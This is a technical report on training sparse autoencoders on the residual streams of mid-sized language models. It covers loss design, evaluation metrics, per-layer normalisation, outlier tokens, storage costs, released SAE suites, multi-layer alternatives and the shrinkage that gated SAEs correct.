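# Training sparse autoencoders on the residual streams of mid-sized language models: gated and standard designs, choice of text, and repetition in model-generated data

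## What a sparse autoencoder does to a model's residual stream

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. A language model turns the text it reads into long lists of numbers that tell a person almost nothing. An SAE rewrites each list as a sum of a few directions, typically a few dozen to a couple of hundred, from a learned dictionary of many thousands. Researchers hope that each direction stands for something a person can recognise. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reported one that responded to Arabic script in a tiny one-layer model. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) reported one for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial model from the AI company Anthropic.

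### The residual stream and superposition

Most language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and give each token a vector of up to a few thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which carries information from one token to another, and an MLP part (a small feed-forward network), which works on each token separately. Each part takes the vector as input and adds its output to it, so every token has a running total that continues through all the layers. This total is called the residual stream. The view of the transformer built around it comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). After the last layer, the model converts the total into a probability for every possible next token.

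Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, has 36 layers and residual stream vectors with 4,096 entries, according to the Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a collection of SAEs for the Qwen models. A text of 1,000 tokens therefore produces 36,000 vectors. This report uses "activation" to mean one of these vectors, the residual stream at one layer for one token.

Interpreting a network one unit at a time mostly fails. In the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied, a single neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Neurons like this are called polysemantic. The individual coordinates of the residual stream are even harder to interpret, because nothing in the architecture singles them out. In theory, one could rotate the whole space, undo the rotation in the weights that read from it, and have a model with exactly the same outputs.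 In trained models, however, some coordinates do have special significance. *Privileged bases in the transformer residual stream* discusses this finding and tentatively attributes it to the Adam optimiser, the algorithm that most developers use to train these models.

The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is the superposition hypothesis, that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed this happening in a miniature network that had to represent five features in two dimensions. When all the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.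 Overlap causes interference, because an active feature also registers weakly as its neighbours, but this matters little if features seldom occur together. A space of n dimensions holds only n directions at exact right angles, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n. For real language models the evidence is less direct. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, found that four families of open models match the predictions of a toy model with strong superposition. Their argument relies on how a model fits its fifty thousand or more tokens into a few thousand dimensions, so it probably applies more to the model's input and output ends than to its middle layers.

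### The standard SAE

If each activation really is a sum of a few directions out of a very large set, one can try to recover the set from many examples. The standard SAE does it with one hidden layer, which is much wider than the activation. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, write it, following Bricken and colleagues, as

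f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Here x is the activation, f is the list of latent activations and x̂ is the reconstruction. A latent is one hidden unit of the SAE. The encoder first subtracts b_dec, a learned offset that marks the centre of the data. It then uses each row of W_enc to measure how far the result points in that row's direction, and adds b_enc, whose negative entries act as thresholds. ReLU sets negative values to zero, which in a trained SAE leaves nearly all of f at zero. The decoder multiplies each active latent's column of W_dec by that latent's activation, sums the results and adds b_dec back. The columns of W_dec are the dictionary, and the number of columns is the dictionary's width.

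A latent thus has two vectors, an encoder row used to detect when the latent should be active and a decoder direction that it adds to the reconstruction. Bricken and colleagues found that the two diverge in training if they aren't forced to be equal. When several latents have similar decoder directions, their encoder rows are less similar, which makes each latent less likely to activate when only another should.

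Training minimises

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, the sum of the latent activations times a coefficient λ. Without the penalty, an SAE with more latents than dimensions could use any number of them to reconstruct its input, and the result would be no easier to read than the original vector. The sum of activations is a substitute for the number of active latents, which changes in jumps and so gives no gradient. A larger λ means fewer active latents and a worse reconstruction. The penalty also causes shrinkage, which means it pulls every latent activation below the value that would give the best reconstruction. The gated encoder exists mainly to remove this effect.

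The penalty can also be lowered without changing the reconstruction. If a latent is active at 4 and its decoder column has length 1, shrinking the activation to 0.4 and stretching the column to length 10 gives the same reconstruction but cuts the latent's penalty by nine tenths. Training would keep doing this indefinitely, and λ would no longer have its intended effect. The usual remedy is to hold every decoder column at length 1. The simplest way is to rescale the columns after each update, though Bricken and colleagues got a slightly lower loss by also removing, before the update, the part of the gradient that would have changed a column's length. Templeton and colleagues left the columns free and multiplied each activation in the penalty by the length of its column, which solves the problem equally well.

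Many recent SAEs drop the penalty. TopK SAEs keep the k largest latent activations for each token and set the rest to zero. Some of the figures below come from TopK SAEs, but the measures mean the same thing for both types.

### One training step

The language model processes text as it would in ordinary use, with its weights frozen, while the training code copies the residual stream at the chosen layer. Each token position becomes a separate training example. *DLM-Scope* (2026) gives settings for a quick check that use 8 sequences of 2,048 tokens, so one pass through the model yields 16,384 activations. The SAE doesn't receive the text or any information about which activations were neighbours.

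Next comes shuffling. Activations from one document resemble each other, and a batch made of a single recipe or a single court ruling would push the SAE towards that document. Bricken and colleagues ran 40 million stretches of text through their model, took activations at 250 tokens from each and mixed them, so that every batch of 8,192 came from many different contexts. They trained on MLP activations, but the loop is the same for the residual stream. (Whether to store activations on disk or produce them as needed, and how to scale them, are practical matters that depend on the number of layers.)

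The SAE then encodes and decodes the batch, and the training code computes the average loss and adjusts W_enc, b_enc, W_dec and b_dec a little to reduce it. Bricken and colleagues repeated this a million times on just over 8 billion activations, without using any twice. They report that avoiding repeats mattered for the results. The loss doesn't involve the next token or human labels, so researchers have to check afterwards whether a latent means anything to a person or affects what the model does.

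The choice of text affects this procedure only by determining which activations x occur and how often. The person training the SAE sets λ, the width and the layer, and the frozen weights determine how a given text becomes activations, but the SAE learns only from x. The offset b_dec depends on where the activations lie. A latent learns only from tokens on which it is active, and the reconstruction error is an average, so common properties count for more than rare ones. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the tokens in the Bricken study, or about 11 in a batch of 8,192, which was enough for the SAE to learn a latent for it. Without any Arabic in the text, the SAE could not have learned this latent, however well the model itself handled Arabic.

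Some of what an SAE finds may reflect the text more than the model. To test this, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries of their model's weight matrices, which destroyed everything it had learned, and trained an SAE on the shuffled model. Many latents still fired on a single token, such as "file" or "nature". Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts like computer code, and the researchers could find no sensible interpretation for them. So the trained model does add structure of its own, but a latent that tracks one token is weak evidence of that structure.

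### How to tell whether an SAE is any good

L0 is the average number of latents active per token. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), who introduced the *SAEBench* suite of SAE tests, recommend comparing SAEs at several L0 values between 20 and 200 because many other scores change with L0. The Qwen-Scope SAEs have an L0 of 50 or 100. L0 doesn't measure how accurately an SAE reconstructs the residual stream, so a second metric is needed for that.

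Explained variance is one measure of how well an SAE reconstructs activations. It is 1 minus the ratio of the average squared reconstruction error to the average squared distance of the activations from their mean. An SAE that always returned the mean would score 0%. The three SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet each scored at least 65%. The score can vary a great deal between layers at similar sparsity. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) used published SAEs for every layer of Gemma-2-2B, an open Google model, choosing the one with L0 closest to 100 at each layer. On that study's task prompts, the SAEs left 6% of the variance unexplained at layer 0 and 53% at layer 22.

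A very high explained variance can also be nearly uninformative. Some models produce massive activations, which are huge values in a few coordinates at a few tokens, and these put most of the variance along one direction. In Qwen-2.5-7B, that direction holds about 99.9% of the variance. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained SAEs on this model that explained 99.96% of the variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. The variance outside that direction is only about 0.11% of the total, so leaving a third of it unexplained lowers the explained variance by about 0.04 percentage points.

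Loss recovered tests the reconstruction on the model itself. The model's own loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. One measures this loss three times: with the model untouched (clean), with the SAE's reconstruction put in place of the activation at the chosen layer (spliced), and with zeros put there (zeroed). Then

loss recovered = (zeroed − spliced) / (zeroed − clean)

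With a clean loss of 2.0, a spliced loss of 2.2 and a zeroed loss of 10.0, the score is 7.8 / 8.0, or 97.5%. Perplexity still rises by about 22%, from 7.4 to 9.0, which is a larger change than the score suggests. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, and can be read as the number of equally likely tokens that would give the same loss.

| Loss after the swap | Perplexity | Loss recovered |
| --- | --- | --- |
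| 2.0 (perfect reconstruction) | 7.4 | 100% |
| 2.2 | 9.0 | 97.5% |
| 2.8 | 16.4 | 90% |
| 10.0 (zeros) | about 22,000 | 0% |

A rise of 0.2 in loss raises perplexity by 22%, and an SAE that more than doubles the perplexity still scores 90%. Scores are this high because the baseline is so poor that almost any SAE looks good by comparison. The baseline zeroes the residual stream, which removes everything the model has computed for a token so far. The resulting loss of 10 is close to the 10.8 expected from guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens.

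Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) give the clearest real case in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. Their SAE with 16 million latents, spliced into GPT-4, recovered 98.2% of the loss, but the resulting model predicted text only about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. Improvements near the top of the scale also look smaller than they are. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), one SAE design for Qwen3-8B scored 0.984 after 5 million training tokens and 0.989 after 500 million, yet the unrecovered part shrank by nearly a third. It is safer to read the raw rise in loss (0.2 in the example) alongside the percentage, particularly when comparing layers, since the zeroed loss may differ between them.

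Averages over all latents hide differences between individual ones, so researchers also look at how often each latent fires. Gao and colleagues and Templeton and colleagues both count a latent as dead if it doesn't fire for 10 million tokens. By this test, 2% of the latents were dead in Templeton's SAE with about 1 million latents, 35% in the one with 4 million and 65% in the one with 34 million. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% dead latents without countermeasures, and 7% in their largest SAE with them. Dead latents waste width, but the count depends on the sample because a latent for Korean will look dead on English text. Some latents are also neither clearly dead nor clearly active. Bricken and colleagues found a cluster of latents that fired on roughly one token in ten million, and almost none of them were interpretable.

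Dense latents, by contrast, are active on a large share of all tokens. Their cut-off is less precise. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) says only that latents should be "neither too frequent nor inactive". A latent that is active on half of all tokens is hard to tie to any one property of the text, and it adds 0.5 to the average L0.

None of these numbers measures whether latents make sense to people. An infinitely wide SAE could store one latent for every possible activation, reach perfect reconstruction with an L0 of 1, and explain nothing. Milder versions of this problem occur in practice. After testing more than 200 SAEs, Karvonen and colleagues concluded that better sparsity and reconstruction do not reliably improve results on tasks such as separating related concepts. The Matryoshka SAE, for example, was slightly worse on the usual scores but clearly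 better at separating concepts.

### Why mid-sized models

Mid-sized here means roughly 1 to 10 billion parameters. Models in this range include Pythia-2.8B, Gemma-2-2B and 9B, Llama-3.1-8B and the smaller Qwen3 models. Most measurements in this field come from these models or smaller ones.

These mid-sized models are open, so researchers can copy activations out to train an SAE and write reconstructions back in to score it, which they couldn't do through a chat window. The models are also capable enough to have behaviours worth explaining, while a one-layer model has few. *Qwen-Scope* describes a Qwen3 model that began answering an English prompt in English and switched to Chinese partway. The team ranked the latents by activation, found a strongly active one for Chinese text, and suppressed it, and the mixing stopped.

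The deciding factor is probably compute, because each layer needs its own SAE. The Qwen-Scope SAEs for Qwen3-8B have 65,536 latents each, so one SAE has about 537 million weights, and a full set for 36 layers has 19 billion, more than twice as many as the model. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) reports that training each SAE on GPT-2 small took 20 hours on one A100 graphics processor, at 1 billion tokens. At that rate, the study's 24 residual-stream SAEs would take 480 hours, even though the model's residual-stream vector has only 768 entries. The work on Claude 3 Sonnet covered only the layer halfway through the model, and the SAE on GPT-4 also covered a single layer. Qwen-Scope now includes every layer of a model with 27 billion parameters, and Google's Gemma Scope 2, as *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026)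 describes it, covers the Gemma 3 family from 270 million parameters to 27 billion. But those sets come from the companies that built the models. For most other groups, training SAEs on every layer is still practical only for models of a few billion parameters.

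## Setting up training across many layers

A full set of SAEs takes one training run per layer, and layers differ enough that settings that work at one can fail at another. The choices below are in roughly the order they have to be made. The worked figures assume a model with the shape of Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers and residual stream vectors of 4,096 entries.

### Where to read the stream, and at which layers

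The vector after one layer (often called a block) is the same as the vector before the next, so apart from the labels, reading before or after each layer differs only at the two ends of the model. Reading before every layer includes the token embeddings, which the model hasn't worked on yet, and misses what the last layer adds. Reading after every layer does the opposite. In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2025) read after each layer because they were interested in what the model computes. They still left the last layer out of their cross-layer comparisons, since its activations represent the model's next-token prediction rather than an intermediate step.

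Layer labels cause mistakes because papers number layers differently. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), which describes Google's SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, counts layers from 0, while *Qwen-Scope* counts them from 1. "Layer 12" is therefore the thirteenth block in *Gemma Scope* and the twelfth in *Qwen-Scope*.

One can also train sparse autoencoders on the attention or MLP output before it is added to the residual stream. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) found in *Gemma Scope 2* that replacing activations with their reconstructions raised the model's loss more for the residual stream than for either output. This is unsurprising, since a residual stream reconstruction replaces everything the model has computed for a token so far.

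An SAE is specific to its layer, so training on every third layer and reusing each SAE for the layers around it gives worse reconstructions, even though neighbouring layers have similar activations. Lawson and colleagues tested this reuse on Pythia-70M, a model with six layers. An SAE trained on the first layer left 7% of the variance unexplained there and 38% one layer later. For an SAE trained on the third layer, the unexplained variance rose from 10% to 44%. Adjacent layers are more alike in larger models, so the increase may be smaller there.

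The choice of layers therefore depends on how the SAEs will be used. Tracing a behaviour through the whole model requires SAEs on every layer, while steering or detecting one property may need only a few layers. McDougall and colleagues trained SAEs with about 16,000 and 256,000 latents on every layer of the Gemma 3 models. For four layers, at roughly 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the model's depth, they also trained SAEs of other widths, up to a million latents.

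### Width

With 32,768 latents, eight times the length of the activation, the encoder and decoder each have 4,096 × 32,768 weights. Together they have about 268 million weights per layer and 8.6 billion across 32 layers, slightly more than the language model. If the number of latents is 32 times the activation length, the total is 34 billion.

In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs of both widths on every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The wider SAEs reconstructed better at the same L0 and had some latents with no counterpart in the narrower ones. In one example, from layer 15, the wide SAE had a latent for Brexit, while the closest latent in the narrow SAE responded to historical movements in general.

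Using the same width at every layer makes sense even if some layers don't need one that large. Differences in dead latents or reconstruction error are then evidence about the layers, since the width can't have caused them.

### Sparsity and the size of the activations

A single L1 coefficient gives different sparsity at different layers because the norm (length) of the activations grows with depth. Lawson and colleagues measured this growth in the Pythia models. Lieberum and colleagues report that norms in Gemma 2 can vary by several orders of magnitude between layers and between the points where activations are read.

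Suppose the activations at one layer are c times as long as at another and otherwise identical. In the standard loss, the squared error grows by a factor of c² but the L1 penalty only by c. Dividing the loss by c² shows that the effective coefficient is λ/c. If the activations are ten times as long, the same λ is a tenth as strong, and more latents stay active. The effect is larger for SAEs whose loss penalises the number of active latents, as in the JumpReLU design, because that number doesn't change with scale and the effective coefficient falls to λ/c².

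Bloom (2024), in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, trained an early full set of SAEs for GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers and 768-entry vectors. The 12 SAEs had about 25,000 latents each and trained on 300 million tokens of web text, all with the same L1 coefficient. The model's loss without any SAE was about 3.3.

| Layer | L0 | Variance explained | Latents alive | Loss after the swap |
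| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 12.2 | 99.2% | 80% | 3.32 |
| 3 | 25.8 | 97.0% | 86% | 3.48 |
| 6 | 49.7 | 93.9% | 100% | 3.44 |
| 9 | 71.1 | 92.1% | 100% | 3.45 |
| 10 | 53.8 | 91.1% | 100% | 3.52 |
| 11 | 59.2 | 93.3% | 100% | 3.57 |

(The post's summary gives an L0 of 5 for the first layer, but its table gives 12.2.) Georg Lang pointed out to Bloom that L0 should rise if the coefficient is fixed and the norms grow. That can't be the whole explanation, because a weaker penalty should also improve the reconstruction, and the variance explained mostly fell with depth. Deeper activations in GPT-2 are probably also harder to write as a short sum, but a run with one coefficient can't separate the two effects.

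In the same run, Bloom used ghost gradients, an extra loss term that pushes dead latents towards whatever the SAE is failing to reconstruct, and at first credited them with the low number of dead latents. A reader then found that the code applied a ReLU before an exponential, so a dead latent, whose input to the ReLU is negative, always came out as exactly 1 and its encoder row got no gradient from the term. Bloom had halved the width from about 50,000 latents at around the same time, and later concluded that the smaller width explained much of the improvement. A corrected version did reduce dead latents further. The SAEs trained with the bug were still quite good, and the bug had not been visible in the headline numbers.

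The usual remedy for growing norms is to multiply all the activations at a layer by one fixed number before training. Lieberum and colleagues choose the number that makes the average squared norm 1, while He and colleagues make the average norm √4,096, or 64. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) also scales by the average norm. With any of these methods, the same learning rate and penalty transfer between layers much more reliably.

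The scaling can be folded into the SAE after training, so its users don't have to apply it themselves. If the SAE was trained on s·x instead of x, dividing both bias vectors by s gives an SAE that takes raw activations and returns raw reconstructions. Its latent activations are then in raw units too, so an activation of 20 may be strong at layer 3 and weak at layer 30.

Even when activations have equal norms across layers, SAEs can raise the model's loss more at some layers than at others. He et al. normalised every layer and compared standard and TopK SAEs at three depths. Replacing the activations with the SAEs' reconstructions raised the loss by roughly 0.1 to 0.2 at layer 7 and 0.3 to 0.5 at layer 23, although explained variance was slightly higher at layer 23. Their explained variance isn't comparable with other suites' because they divide the error by the activation's squared length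 instead of its squared distance from the mean. Keeping the increase in loss equal across layers therefore requires a higher L0 at some layers than at others.

There are several ways to hit a chosen L0. With a TopK SAE, one sets k directly, but every token then gets the same number of latents. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) note in *Beyond a Bag of Features* that a latent that becomes active therefore always forces another one off. McDougall and colleagues instead penalise the squared difference between the number of active latents and a target, with targets of 10 and 100 at every layer. An L1 penalty doesn't set L0 directly, so one has to try a few coefficients per layer on a short run. Training SAEs at two sparsity levels per layer, as was done for several of the released suites, is an easy precaution because one can choose between them after measuring the damage.

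Introducing sparsity gradually also helps. He et al. lowered the number of latents allowed to activate at once from 4,096 to 50 over the first tenth of training, and nearly all latents were active throughout. Without the gradual start, latents didn't begin to activate until about a third of the way through training. Both runs ended with the same reconstruction error.

### Tokens with outlier norms

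Rescaling a whole layer doesn't help with individual tokens whose norms are far from the rest. These tokens have the massive activations described earlier, which occur most often at the first token of a text. Early MLP layers produce these activations, and later attention heads attend heavily to the tokens that have them. Their values depend little on what the text is about, but the language model relies on them, so one can't simply delete them.

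Outlier tokens with very large norms can distort the normalisation. If one token in 1,024 has a norm 100 times the usual, the average squared norm is about 11 times that of an ordinary token. Scaling the activations so that this average is 1 leaves ordinary tokens with a norm of about 0.3 and makes the L1 penalty on them more than three times as strong as intended. The scaling factor should therefore be computed after removing outliers.

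Outliers also take up latents. Delisle and Tan found that on tokens with massive activations, about 63 of the 64 active latents in TopK SAEs for GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B were at least slightly aligned with the dominant direction. SAEs from different training runs reconstructed that direction with different latents. In the worst-affected models, an average of at least 43 of the 50 latents whose removal hurt the model most had no match in a second run.

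The simplest fix is to leave out the special tokens that mark the start and end of a text, as both Lieberum et al. and He et al. do. Whether this is enough depends on the model. Delisle and Tan found that dropping the first position in Llama-3.1-8B reduced the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3%. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the share stayed at 99.7%, so the outliers must also occur elsewhere in the text.

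A filter on the norm catches those as well. *Qwen-Scope* removes activations with extremely large norms but doesn't give the cut-off. Delisle and Tan tried cut-offs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median norm on Qwen-Scope's models. Each removed about 0.8% of activations at the early and middle layers they tested, so the exact value probably matters little. The filter keeps these activations out of the SAE's training, so the SAE should not replace them when it is spliced into the model.

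Delisle and Tan propose a third option, which keeps every token. They compute the dominant direction, subtract each activation's component along it, train the SAE on the remainder and add the component back to the reconstruction. The error outside that direction fell by 33.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B but by only 0.8–4.9% in the other models. Consistency improved more. In the models with the problem, the share of the 50 most important latents that reappeared in a second run rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%.

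Layers also differ in how much of this they need. In Pythia-1.4B, the dominant direction accounted for 93% to 94% of the variance at layers 3 and 12 but only 11% at the last layer, where removing it made no difference to consistency. Plotting the norm by token position for each layer takes a few minutes and shows which layers have the problem.

### Disk, buffer and precision

An activation with 4,096 entries at 16 bits each takes 8,192 bytes. Storing one for each of 500 million tokens takes about 4.1 TB for one layer and 131 TB for 32 layers.

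| | One layer | 32 layers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Activations for one token | 8 KiB | 256 KiB |
| Activations for 500 million tokens | 4.1 TB | 131 TB |
| Buffer of 500,000 tokens | 4.1 GB | 131 GB |
| SAE weights at 32,768 latents | 268 million | 8.6 billion |
| Memory to train them at 16 bytes per weight | 4.3 GB | 137 GB |

(The last row assumes 32-bit numbers and the Adam optimiser, which needs the weight, its gradient and two running averages.)

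Lieberum and colleagues at Google stored about 20 PiB of activations at 32-bit precision. They estimated that keeping the data for 10 to 100 days cost at most a tenth as much as generating it again. Storing the activations also let them retrain SAEs whenever they wanted, for example to try another penalty. But training a single SAE on Gemma 2 9B at full speed required reading more than 1 GiB per second from disk, so they built servers that read each batch once and passed it to several training jobs.

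They would skip storing activations on disk if space is limited, fast reads are unavailable, or the settings are known in advance. A university group training on 32 layers usually meets at least one of these conditions. The alternative is a buffer that holds a few hundred thousand activations in memory. The language model fills the buffer, and the SAE trains on random draws from it. When half the activations have been used, the model refills the buffer and the code reshuffles it. Bloom used a buffer of about 500,000 tokens. This method let He and colleagues train an SAE for an 8-billion-parameter model on a single A100 graphics processor. The drawback is that training a second SAE with a different width at the same layer requires generating the same activations again.

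It is unclear how well these buffers mix the data. Lieberum and colleagues shuffled within groups of about a million activations and guessed that a perfect shuffle would make no significant difference, but they didn't test this.

When training SAEs on many layers, one forward pass should supply activations to as many SAEs as memory allows. A forward pass takes about 2 operations per weight for each token, and a training step takes about 6. Running an 8-billion-parameter model therefore takes 16 billion operations per token, and updating 32 SAEs takes about 52 billion. The total is about 68 billion with a shared pass, compared with about 316 billion for 32 separate runs, even if each run stops the model at the layer it needs. All 32 SAEs won't fit on one 80 GB processor beside the model, but a group of ten or eleven will if the buffers are kept in the computer's main memory. Training the SAEs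 in three such groups would take at most 100 billion operations per token.

*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) reports that training 30 SAEs on about 500 million tokens each took 17 hours for Gemma-2-2B and 60 hours for Gemma-2-9B on two A800 processors. Peak memory was 20 GB and 70 GB, respectively. At 2 hours per SAE, training one for each of Gemma-2-9B's 42 layers would take about three and a half days.

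Storing activations in 16 bits seems to be precise enough. He and colleagues used the 16-bit format bfloat16 throughout and saw no loss of accuracy. Bfloat16 covers the same range as 32-bit numbers with fewer digits, whereas the older float16 format can't represent values above about 65,000, which massive activations may exceed. It is safer to keep the activations in bfloat16 and the SAE's weights in 32 bits, because Adam's updates are often too small to change a 16-bit weight. Delisle and Tan did this for the Gemma models.

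### Released suites

Four suites already cover every layer of at least one mid-sized model, so some readers won't need to train anything.

| Suite | Models with every layer | Sites | SAE type | Widths at every layer | Training tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 2B and 9B | Residual stream, attention output, MLP output | JumpReLU | 16K and 65K (2B); 16K and 131K (9B) | 4 billion at 16K, 8 billion at the larger widths |
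| Llama Scope | Llama-3.1-8B | The same three, plus transcoders | TopK, converted to JumpReLU | 32K and 128K | SlimPajama; total not given |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B | The same three, plus transcoders | JumpReLU | 16K and 256K | Gemma 3 pretraining mix; total not given |
| Qwen-Scope | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, 1.7B to 35B | Residual stream | TopK | 16 times the activation length; up to 64 times in mixture-of-experts models | Sampled from Qwen's own pretraining data |

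Transcoders are related to SAEs but predict an MLP's output from its input. Lieberum and colleagues' work at Google is hard to match in scale. They released over 2,000 SAEs, counting the different sparsity levels, and used more than 20% of GPT-3's training compute.

Comparing these suites' reported reconstruction scores requires care because each suite treats outliers differently. Delisle and Tan divided the share of variance each suite leaves unexplained outside the dominant direction by the share it leaves unexplained overall. A ratio of 1 means that outliers aren't inflating the score. The typical ratio was between 1.02 and 1.05 for Gemma Scope and Llama Scope and 2.1 for Gemma Scope 2. For Qwen-Scope, it was 98.8 on all tokens but about 1.03 when extreme tokens were excluded. Evaluation therefore has to apply the same filter as training, and the high Qwen-Scope ratio doesn't mean that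 the SAEs are bad.

A suite of SAEs trained on a base model often works on its chat version. He et al. ran their SAEs on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with real chat histories and found no significant degradation except at the last layer. At layer 15, the wide SAE raised the loss by 0.090 in the chat model and 0.162 in the base model. They attribute the smaller increase in the chat model to the chat text being less sensitive to errors, not to a better fit.

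### Alternatives to one SAE per layer

Training a separate SAE on each layer is inefficient because much of what the residual stream contains at layer 12, for example, was already there at layer 11. The two SAEs learn largely the same features, and nothing links a latent in one to its counterpart in the other.

Lawson and colleagues trained a single dictionary for the whole model, which they call a multi-layer SAE. It is an ordinary TopK SAE trained on activations from all layers, with each layer's activation treated as a separate example. They standardise the activations and divide the error by the variance so that the layers with the largest norms don't dominate the loss. Training takes about as much compute as training one SAE per layer on the same tokens, because the number of examples is the same, but the single dictionary has fewer weights. With 262,144 latents, 64 times the activation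 length in the running example, it has 2.1 billion weights, a quarter of the total for 32 separate SAEs with 32,768 latents each.

They expected a latent to switch on at some layer and stay on through the later ones. To test this, they measured the spread of each latent's activity over the layers by the variance of the layer number. Over 10 million tokens, the average latent's variance was 54% to 88% of the variance for all latents together. For a single token, it was only about 1% to 10% of the latent's overall variance. So a latent might be active at layer 5 for one token and at layer 9 for another, but it seldom stays on from layer 5 to layer 9 for the same token. The single dictionary therefore doesn't make it much easier to follow a feature through the model, which was the main reason to want one.

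The multi-layer SAE's reconstructions were of mixed quality. On Pythia-70M it was close to the separate SAEs, leaving 7% to 14% of the variance unexplained, depending on the layer. On Gemma 2 2B it raised the loss by 1.48 on average, even after about 2.5 billion tokens of training. On GPT-2 small it raised the loss by 0.76, compared with 0.02 to 0.27 for Bloom's separate SAEs. This comparison doesn't favour the multi-layer SAE, though L0 and the training text also differed.

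A crosscoder gives each latent a separate decoder direction for each of several layers, so it can represent a feature that persists while its direction changes. McDougall and colleagues trained crosscoders on four layers of each Gemma 3 model. They stopped at four because the number of weights grows with the square of the number of layers. To save time, they started from trained single-layer SAEs, so a crosscoder adds to a set of per-layer SAEs more than it replaces them.

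Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, keep one SAE per layer but change what the later ones have to learn. For each pair of consecutive chosen layers, they fit an affine map (a matrix A and an offset c) that predicts the later activation from the earlier one. They then train the later SAE only on the residual

r = h_later − (A h_earlier + c)

The reconstruction of the full activation is the SAE's output plus the map applied to the earlier layer's reconstruction. Fitting the maps took 500,000 tokens, compared with 500 million for each SAE. A single forward pass supplied the activations for all the chosen layers.

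The benefit appears when several SAEs are in the model at once. With ordinary SAEs, each later SAE receives activations that earlier reconstructions have altered, and the errors interact. Poduval and colleagues replaced four to seven layers of Gemma-2-9B together, at an L0 of 160. Ordinary SAEs raised the loss by 1.59 to 2.37, depending on the layers chosen. ReSAEs raised it by 0.74 to 1.09, which is about half as much but still leaves the model badly damaged. On Pythia-1.4B, with four layers replaced, ReSAEs did better than ordinary SAEs at L0 values of 160 and 320 but worse at very low values.

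On Pythia-1.4B they explained less of the variance than ordinary SAEs did (78% to 86%, compared with 82% to 90%). They did better when a classifier had to identify a text's topic or language from a few latents, but usually worse when the task was to remove a misleading association without harming the rest.

The maps add little storage at this scale. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million entries, so 31 of them have about 520 million, roughly as many as two extra SAEs. Dependence between layers is the larger drawback. Reconstructing layer 18 requires first reconstructing the chosen layers before it, so a poor SAE early in the chain affects everything after it. Poduval and colleagues tested only layers spaced four to eight apart, and with adjacent layers the map would explain more and leave the SAE less to learn. A feature that arises at layer 6 and carries on unchanged may have no latent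 at layer 12 at all. This design suits studying what each layer adds, but ordinary SAEs are better for finding what is present at a given layer.

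## How a gated sparse autoencoder works

Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind designed the gated SAE to correct the shrinkage that the L1 penalty causes. It splits the encoder into two parts. One part, to which the penalty applies, determines which latents are active, and the other computes how strongly they are active.

### Shrinkage

Take an SAE with a single latent whose decoder column has length 1, and an activation made up of one feature with magnitude 1. If the latent activation is f, the standard loss is

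(1 − f)² + λf

Its derivative, −2(1 − f) + λ, is zero at

f = 1 − λ/2

With λ = 1, the loss is lowest at f = 0.5, where it is 0.75. Setting f = 1 would reconstruct the feature perfectly, but the loss would be 1.

Wright and Sharkey (2024), in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, derived this result and extended it to features of any magnitude g. The best latent activation is g − λ/2, or zero if g is smaller than λ/2, so weaker features lose a larger share of their magnitude. With λ = 1, a magnitude of 10 becomes 9.5, a magnitude of 1 becomes 0.5, and a magnitude of 0.4 becomes zero. This also distorts comparisons between tokens. If a feature has magnitude 1 on one token and 2 on another, the latent activations are 0.5 and 1.5, so the feature seems three times as strong on the second token instead of twice as strong.

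The formula doesn't include how often the feature occurs, because the penalty and the error both apply only when the feature is present. Wright and Sharkey checked this on SAEs for all six layers of Pythia-70M. They fine-tuned the decoder and a scaling factor for each latent without the penalty, and looked at which latents grew. Weakly active latents grew by a larger factor, as the formula predicts, but so did latents that fired often, which the formula doesn't account for. The one-latent calculation ignores interference between latents, so it is probably incomplete.

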